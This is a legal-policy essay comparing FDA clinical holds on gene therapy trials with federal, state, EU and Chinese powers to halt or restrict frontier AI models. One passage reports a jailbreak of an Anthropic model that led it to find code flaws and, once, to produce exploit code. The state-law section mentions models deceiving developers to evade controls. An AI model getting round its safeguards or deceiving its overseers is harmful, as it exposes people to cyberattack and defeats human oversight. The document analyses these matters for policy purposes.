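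The FDA can stop a trial before anyone in it is injured, because the main ground for a hold covers patients who "are or would be exposed" to an unreasonable risk. Missing information is also enough for a hold. *Clinical Hold Decision*, a page from the handbook of the FDA's drug centre, says the centre uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study can proceed without unreasonable risk. Gene therapy belonged to the biologics centre, but both centres apply the same regulation. Another ground, an incomplete investigator brochure, would have fitted any trial whose doctors had not yet received a warning about leukaemia.

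The FDA did not say in its announcement which ground it relied on. The wording suggests the ground was missing information, since the FDA said that some trials might be suitable to continue once their sponsors had updated them "to reflect this new risk information". If so, the hold is consistent with Noguchi's statement. The FDA had no evidence that the patients were in danger, but the sponsors had not yet shown that the risk was acceptable. Noguchi gave a similar explanation, saying that there were "things going on here that we really don't understand".

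This rule could also benefit a company that had the right safety data. Introgen, a Texas company, was testing a cancer treatment that used an adenovirus, which normally leaves the cell's own DNA intact. The 2003 hold did not cover it. Introgen's chief medical officer told BioWorld that the FDA had also let the company's trials continue after Gelsinger's death in an adenovirus trial, because the company had safety data to show. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his account fits a system that makes the sponsor responsible for removing doubt.

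The NIH's expert panel reviewed much the same evidence as the FDA but reached a different conclusion. On 10 February the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee voted 10 to 0 to recommend limiting retroviral gene therapy for X-SCID to children whose stem-cell transplants had failed or who had no suitable donor. It found too little data, and too few harms directly attributable to the vectors, to justify stopping all other retroviral studies. The panel looked for enough evidence to justify stopping a trial, while the FDA could require enough evidence to justify continuing one, so the same thin evidence could support both decisions.

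The panel had no say over the holds, but the FDA's own advisers soon reached a similar view. On 28 February they agreed that the 27 trials should be allowed to proceed case by case, according to the Pink Sheet's *Stem Cell Retroviral Gene Therapy Trials May Proceed On Case-By-Case Basis*. When the FDA halted the trials in January, it knew of a specific way the treatment could cause cancer, and two of the nine children in whom it had worked had leukaemia. Doctors could not remove the modified cells once a patient had received them. These facts were a good reason to stop for some weeks and investigate, but they would have been a weak reason to keep a dying cancer patient out of a trial for years.

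### Where the FDA drew the line

The FDA halted trials that put retroviral vectors into stem cells, including trials for diseases other than SCID. It let trials that put these vectors into other cells continue, because those cells multiply far less than stem cells and leukaemia is a disease of multiplying blood cells. Michael Werner of the Biotechnology Industry Organization called the FDA appropriately cautious, but thought the problem looked very specific to retroviruses in the stem cells of SCID patients. If he was right, the September hold on three trials had already been broad enough.

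The NIH made the opposite choice in its January letter, which covered all blood-forming cells and the cells they develop into. Theodore Friedmann, who chaired the panel, explained in February that when the NIH wrote the letter, nobody had established which type of cell caused the leukaemia. That was a sensible reason for caution, but Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) told the panel that his institute's review board had put off considering a trial in mature immune cells because of the letter. His patients had advanced melanoma, with a median survival of under a year. He warned that review boards often treat the panel's recommendations as requirements. Advice from a respected body can therefore stop work that the regulator has chosen not to halt, and researchers have no formal order to challenge.

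Carl June, who had stopped his own HIV trial after the letter, objected that doctors had followed patients with modified mature T cells for hundreds of patient-years without seeing a case of leukaemia. The panel seems to have partly accepted this, since it did not recommend stopping trials of such cells.

### How gene therapy came under the drug law

The FDA brought gene therapy into the IND system by interpreting existing drug and biologics laws, without a new statute from Congress. In October 1993 it published a notice in the Federal Register, *Application of Current Statutory Authorities to Human Somatic Cell Therapy Products and Gene Therapy Products*, which explained how those laws applied to the new treatments. A product that carries genetic material into a patient to treat a disease is legally a drug, because the definition depends on what the product is for. Many gene therapies are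 also biologics, and either label brings a product under the IND rules.

The notice explained the law more than it changed practice. Researchers were already filing INDs for gene therapy before it appeared, since the FDA's letter to sponsors of INDs using a retroviral vector is dated 20 September 1993. After the notice, sponsors could not easily claim that their technique was too new for the old rules. By January 2003, the FDA had ten years of files and a settled basis for its orders.

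Existing law could cover gene therapy because the default ban already applied to any product with a medical purpose. A regulator can issue a notice explaining that a new product falls under an existing ban, but it cannot use a notice to create a ban that isn't in the statute. An AI model built to diagnose disease may fall under medical law because of its intended use. A general-purpose model in training has no intended medical use, and a court could reject an attempt to stretch an old definition to cover it.

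### Two other class-wide stops

Congress has used the IND system to block a whole line of research without asking the FDA to find any risk. Since December 2015, a clause in the agency's yearly funding law has barred it from spending money to acknowledge applications for trials that involve intentionally creating or altering a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The law treats any such application as never received.

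That clause works because its second half treats the application as never received. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money on these applications, the agency could not have objected, and the trial could have begun after 30 days. Under the second half, the 30 days never start, so the default ban stays in place. The sponsor gets no hold letter to answer, so no amount of safety data can get the trial started.

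This kind of stop takes little effort to run and is hard to evade lawfully, but the clause binds the FDA only while Congress keeps renewing it in the funding law. Anyone relying on it has to check its status every fiscal year, including when Congress extends old funding through a stopgap law. The clause also stops only clinical use, and does not prohibit privately funded laboratory work on embryos that nobody intends to implant.

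On 18 June 2025, the FDA announced that it was stopping new trials in which companies sent Americans' living cells to China and other countries it called hostile, had them genetically engineered there, and returned them to US patients. The FDA had defined the class of trials by a biological hazard in 2003, but this time it defined the class by where the cells were engineered. It could therefore stop a trial that used a laboratory in Shanghai while allowing a trial of the identical treatment that used a laboratory in Ohio.

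The legal form is also less clear than in 2003. The FDA called the step a halt in its headline and an immediate review of new trials in its text. It objected partly because some patients had not known or agreed that their cells would go abroad. That objection has a firm basis in the IND rules, which make compliance with the informed consent regulations a condition of running a trial. The fear that a foreign government might exploit Americans' genetic material is a weaker basis for a hold, because the main grounds for one concern danger to the people in the trial. A sponsor that had told its patients everything could reasonably argue that the FDA needed a different power. It might still move the work to the US rather than argue with the agency that would later judge its product.

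### What the halt could not reach

Like any clinical hold, the 2003 halt did not restrict laboratory research. At the February meeting, Naomi Rosenberg, a virologist at Tufts University, suggested several laboratory studies, including work on better small-animal tests and on vectors with added DNA that shields neighbouring genes.

The halt also applied only in the United States, unless a sponsor had included a foreign hospital in a trial under its IND. Each country made its own decision about the French cases, and the decisions differed in timing and breadth. Germany acted first. Its regulator for biological medicines, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), announced after an expert meeting on 17 September that no further patients should receive retrovirally modified cells of any type until further decisions. This covered a wider class of therapies than the FDA's halt and came four months earlier.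 The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France Interferes With Continuation* (2003) reported that the regulator informed investigators in Germany within a day of the second case.

By February the Germans were also deciding trial by trial. They let a trial of donor immune cells continue with a new consent form and a rheumatoid arthritis trial with changes to its protocol. They allowed an HIV trial only under tighter limits on who could join, and kept a trial for an inherited immune disorder on hold. In London, Adrian Thrasher's X-SCID trial had continued after the first case and suspended treatment only in January. A family that could travel might therefore have found a treatment in one country that another had stopped.

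For patients who had already received the cells, the FDA could only require sponsors to warn them and watch for leukaemia. In Paris, von Kalle's team had found two insertions near LMO2 in a third child, who had no sign of disease. Fischer planned to examine the children every three months.

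## Which federal powers reach AI today

The FDA could apply an existing ban to gene therapy, but an administration that wanted to stop an AI training run would have to find the authority in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of such laws by the legal research institute LawAI, concluded that together they could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI, even though President Biden's 2023 AI order was still in force at the time. The table applies a narrower test, which is whether each power could stop a training run inside an American company that uses its own staff, chips and money.

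| Power | What the government can order | Could it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Companies must put certain contracts first, and the president may allocate materials, services and facilities | Only through an untested use of the allocation power |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Companies must hand over information | No |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A ban or conditions on dealings that involve a foreign country or national | No, unless the run has a foreign party |
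| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Closure or seizure of certain electronic devices in a war or national emergency | Conceivably, on an untested reading |
| Export control law | A licence before controlled items or technology go to a foreign country or person | No, but it can keep foreign staff away from the model |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Not quickly, and only if the training itself wronged consumers |
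| Procurement law and the supply-chain-risk label | Conditions on contractors, or loss of government business | No, because a company can give up the business |

### Industrial and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence several times, and official guidance extends the Title I powers to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. An administration could try to use these powers to allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions. It could also order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model.

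LawAI described both ideas and thought them unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic the government used the priorities power for its traditional purpose, to get masks and ventilators made sooner. The second idea also might not stop training, because a developer with enough chips could do the government's work first and keep training at the same time. The Act's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so anyone planning to rely on it has to check whether Congress has extended it.

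Section 705 of the Act lets the government collect information. The Biden administration apparently relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order that required those reports on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A future administration could try to revive the requirement, which would help it learn who was training what but would not oblige developers to stop a training run.

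Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits for actions under the agreements. LawAI's examples include an agreement to pause, or to set how fast training runs grow. Companies now have a reason to want that protection. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But section 708 protects only companies that join an agreement, and a developer that refused could keep training.

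Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. This power might support a rule requiring American developers to pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad, or requiring cloud companies to check which foreigners are renting their chips. The Act excludes personal communications, information and "informational materials", and nobody has settled whether model weights fall within that exception.

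A purely domestic training run has no foreign party, so the exception would not come up. The government might point to a developer's foreign investors, since the Act also covers property in which a foreign national has an interest. It would still have to show that the danger came largely from abroad, which is difficult if the danger comes from an American company's own data centre.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act is the only power in the table that expressly allows equipment to be shut down. In a war or national emergency, the president may close or seize any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Computers emit radiation in that range, and some AI systems can help with navigation, so the text could arguably cover a data centre. But a court would have to accept that Congress's rule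 for radio beacons also covers AI chips. According to LawAI, no president has ever used the power.

### Consumer protection and government contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. It has also reached settlements that required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. If a developer were training a model on such data, the FTC would have a plausible case against the training run itself.

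In most cases the argument would be harder, because a model in training has no customers yet and the people at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered disease are not its consumers in any ordinary sense. The FTC also works through investigations, lawsuits and settlements, which take far longer than the telephone call an FDA division director can use to halt a trial. Its current investigation of several leading AI companies concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC expects to compel documents and testimony from executives, so the investigation may produce information that a regulator could use later.

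The government can influence AI developers as a customer. The president can attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI suggests two clauses. One would require contractors to follow set safety practices when developing frontier models, and the other would bar contractors from dealing with companies that refused to do so. Together these could put heavy pressure on a developer, but a developer willing to lose the business could continue its training run.

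The Department of Defense has already used a harsher procurement tool against Anthropic. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic challenged the label in court. The label threatens a company's sales but does not require it to stop any research, and Anthropic released its two most capable models in June despite the dispute.

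### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It normally does this by publishing a rule or adding to a list of more than 3,000 items. It can act much faster with an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from sending certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. Just Security describes the use of these letters against chip sales to China as fairly regular.

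Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The company may therefore need a licence to show a controlled file to a French engineer in San Francisco, even if the file never leaves the building. It does not need one for US citizens or permanent residents.

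### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required an individual licence for any export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report of the text, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

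The order's licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

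Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the original letter.

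By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried the government. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that the classifier stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments:

- government partners will get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
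- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious misuse and ways around its safeguards;
- it will set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- it will work towards a shared voluntary security standard for the industry.

None of these commitments concerns whether, when or at what scale Anthropic may train its next model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the problem of foreign users. HSF Kramer noted, however, that the company updated its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, a similar order would leave the models available to Americans.

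### What the jailbreak showed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Both sides agree that someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5 but disagree about how serious it was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave it publicly. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that Sacks described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

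Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which publicly available models could also find. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had written the report and that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, every model could produce the same demonstration, including the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

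That comparison is the best technical evidence either side has offered. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers, who could have used a competitor's model. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The jailbreak might still have worked on harder targets that nobody had tried. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the department's assessments to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre tested both its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

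### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

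Each ground has a problem. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that worry. On the statute, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be a good answer under the regulation, but it does not clearly resolve the question about the statute.

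A more basic dispute is whether a user abroad who queries Fable 5 receives an export at all. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the user gets only an answer. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

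Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce could reply. Commerce's best argument is probably based on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. With enough access, a foreign laboratory might gain much of what it would get from the weights. But the export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export.

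Rozenshtein also suggested that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This reading would support controls on dangerous answers better than a ban on all use. The letter named the two models but no particular kinds of answer.

The critics' argument is stronger under the published rules. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

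### What the order left running

The order restricted who could receive two finished models. As News Times and Mayer Brown describe it, the order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos 5 internally, fine-tuning it or training its successor. During the shutdown, Anthropic even trained a new model, the classifier that helped restore access. An FDA hold, by contrast, stops the experiment itself, though the laboratory can stay open.

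Export law could still slow training through the company's foreign employees. If BIS sent a letter naming a model still in training, staff who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents would need a licence to work with its weights or source code. The legal basis would be much firmer than it was for Fable 5's customers, because giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both treat the weights as the clearest case.

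The company would have to move people to other projects, restrict access to parts of its systems and apply for licences. Rozenshtein warns that such a bar could shut out some of the researchers who could fix the problem that worries the government, and over time make it hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. The immediate effect would depend on how many key staff were foreign nationals without permanent residence, and on how quickly BIS granted licences.

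It would not halt training, though, because the remaining staff could keep the run going on the company's own machines. Another accidental shutdown like the one in June would also be unlikely. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not tell which customers were foreign, whereas an employer can check the immigration status of its own staff. A developer that ran short of people might choose to delay its next run.

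### Two voluntary arrangements

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

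The order required agencies to build the framework, but participation is voluntary for developers. It contains no penalty for staying out and no power to delay a release or a training run. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing for the development or release of AI models. Agencies therefore cannot treat the voluntary framework as a source of licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce did not breach the order's wording when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law, though the requirement plainly conflicted with the order's message.

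The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a developer gives up by taking part or what the government does with a bad result.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, goes further into a company's internal work. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts noted. It suggests only that turning the commitments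 into law may make sense "over time".

The companies have since agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

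An auditor who already knows a company's training systems could help a future regulator carry out a halt. Under the accord, however, the auditor reports to the company's own board. If the board lets a training run continue despite an alarming report, the accord gives the government no power to overrule the board.

### Licensing without a statute

Critics on the left and the right argue that the government has nevertheless created a licensing system. From the left, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) relies heavily on what happened to OpenAI two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI had planned a general release of its new model, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.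 OpenAI never received an order, but it had recently seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening.

Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion. He calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise and thinks it may be worse than an "FDA for AI", which he also opposes. A formal regulator would at least have to publish its reasons and work within limits set by Congress. Under the current arrangement, nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous to sell or what would make them safe enough.

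He overstates the FDA's protections when he writes that an established process guarantees due process, since a sponsor under a clinical hold has no right to a hearing. But the sponsor does get written reasons and a deadline for the agency's answer, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic included neither.

The government's defence is partly legal and partly practical. Kessler maintained that BIS had followed its ordinary procedure and acted on the government's own assessment of the risk. He did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Sacks presented the order as a response to one company's refusal to fix one problem. The administration can also point to the text of its June order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the accord's signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead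 of regulating them.

Kessler weakened this defence when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. He answered that BIS could "limit the dissemination of the models" of any developer that ignored the June order, and that the industry now knew this. That answer is hard to reconcile with a voluntary programme. Lutnick also used the language of a licensing authority when he announced that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

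Londoño overreaches in citing Anthropic as an example of the retaliation that companies will probably face if they do not submit to testing. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Cooperating did not protect it, which may be a worse problem, because it means developers cannot rely on cooperation for certainty about how they will be treated. The Center for American Progress is more careful, and allows that the June order may have been legitimate in itself. It objects mainly that the power has no published rules and is held by an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court.

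"De facto licensing" fairly describes the release of the most capable models in June and July 2026, when one company needed a licence and another waited for approval. But the system depends on developers believing that BIS could lawfully do the same again. The legal theory behind the June order is weak, and a developer that went to court might find that it did not need the government's permission.

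The description does not fit training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed approval to begin or continue a run. Kessler threatened to limit the "dissemination" of models, which matters to a company only when it wants to give outsiders access. A developer that kept a new model in its own data centre, with American staff running it, could continue training for as long as it could fund the work.

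## What state, European and Chinese rules reach, and what developers stopped themselves

The US federal government's existing powers apply mostly when a company wants to share a model with outsiders. Three US states, the European Union and China have written rules specifically for AI models, some of which apply before that point. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers models that companies offer on the European market, and China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch.

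The table shows what each set of rules requires at each stage of a model's life, as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | Before or during training | Internal use | Release | After an incident | Express power to stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework | Regular risk summaries to the state | Public report, at release or before | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
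| New York RAISE Act | Filed disclosure statement and published framework | Regular risk summaries | Public report, at release or before | Report in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Filed disclosure statement, and a framework from 2028 | Regular risk summaries | Public report, at release or before | Report in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No |
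| EU AI Act | Notice that a model will pass a size threshold | Little, unless the model is also on the market | Safety duties, with a power to restrict, withdraw or recall | Serious incident reports | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Training data rules, which matter at launch | Exempt if the public has no access | Security assessment and filing before launch | Correction, or suspension of the service | No |

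### The state laws

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train a frontier model, hide an incident and face no penalty under those clauses.

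California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

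The developer must also publish a report on each new model, but it may publish it at release, so officials have no chance to object first. It sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

One of those violations is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If a developer had promised in its framework to stop training once a model showed a certain dangerous ability, and then kept training, the state could fine it. But SB 53 does not require a framework to contain such a promise, and a developer can delete the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

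Lawmakers in California and New York considered stronger powers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that California's initial proposals included outside audits and a mandatory "kill switch" for certain AI. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, then convened an expert group to design a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. The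 amendment replaced the act's text and dropped both provisions.

### A ban on training without a form

Section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) resembles the FDA's default ban. Under it, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois copied the clause. "Develop" naturally covers training, so from January a large developer that trains a frontier model in either state without filing will be breaking the law.

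The filing resembles an investigational new drug application mostly in form. The AI developer has to give its names, addresses, owners and three contact people, but nothing like a sponsor's test results or trial plan. Neither state law provides for a waiting period or a test of the model, or states a ground for refusing a complete filing. Both agencies can require more information on the form, and New York's can also add reporting requirements by regulation, but these powers fall short of a power to refuse permission.

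The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". Both states' penalty clauses cover a "large frontier model", which neither state defines, though both define a "large frontier developer". A company fighting the fine would probably raise that omission first.

New York's Attorney General might also be able to seek a halt to training under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which lets the office ask for a court order against a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, so a judge could conceivably order an unregistered developer to stop training in New York. The developer could then register and resume, however dangerous the model was. It could also train elsewhere, since the Act covers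 only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Officials can still use the register to find out who the large developers are and whom to call, but not which training runs are under way.

### What the states will learn

New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. That starting point is harder to delay than the one in California, where developers have 15 days from "discovering" an incident.

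All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in with no injuries, like the one at Hugging Face, might never become reportable. The FDA requires reports of far less serious warning signs.

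The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, the law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and reporting, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor cannot halt anything, and the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report up to 30 days after the company receives the report. A first violation of the main duties in Illinois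 or New York carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each later violation up to $3 million.

By contrast, a pending federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill would also displace much of the three state laws. Lau and colleagues report that a business group, the Leadership Now Project, asked in November for government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. As worded, the proposal would not cover training.

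### Could the European Commission stop a run?

According to European Commission guidance, the AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A training run for an unreleased model appears to fall within that exclusion.

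Other parts of the Act complicate this. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations in under twelve days. Developers normally plan their computing power in advance, so they should know before a run begins that the model will meet the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run.

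So the Commission may receive notice of a model that is still in training, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

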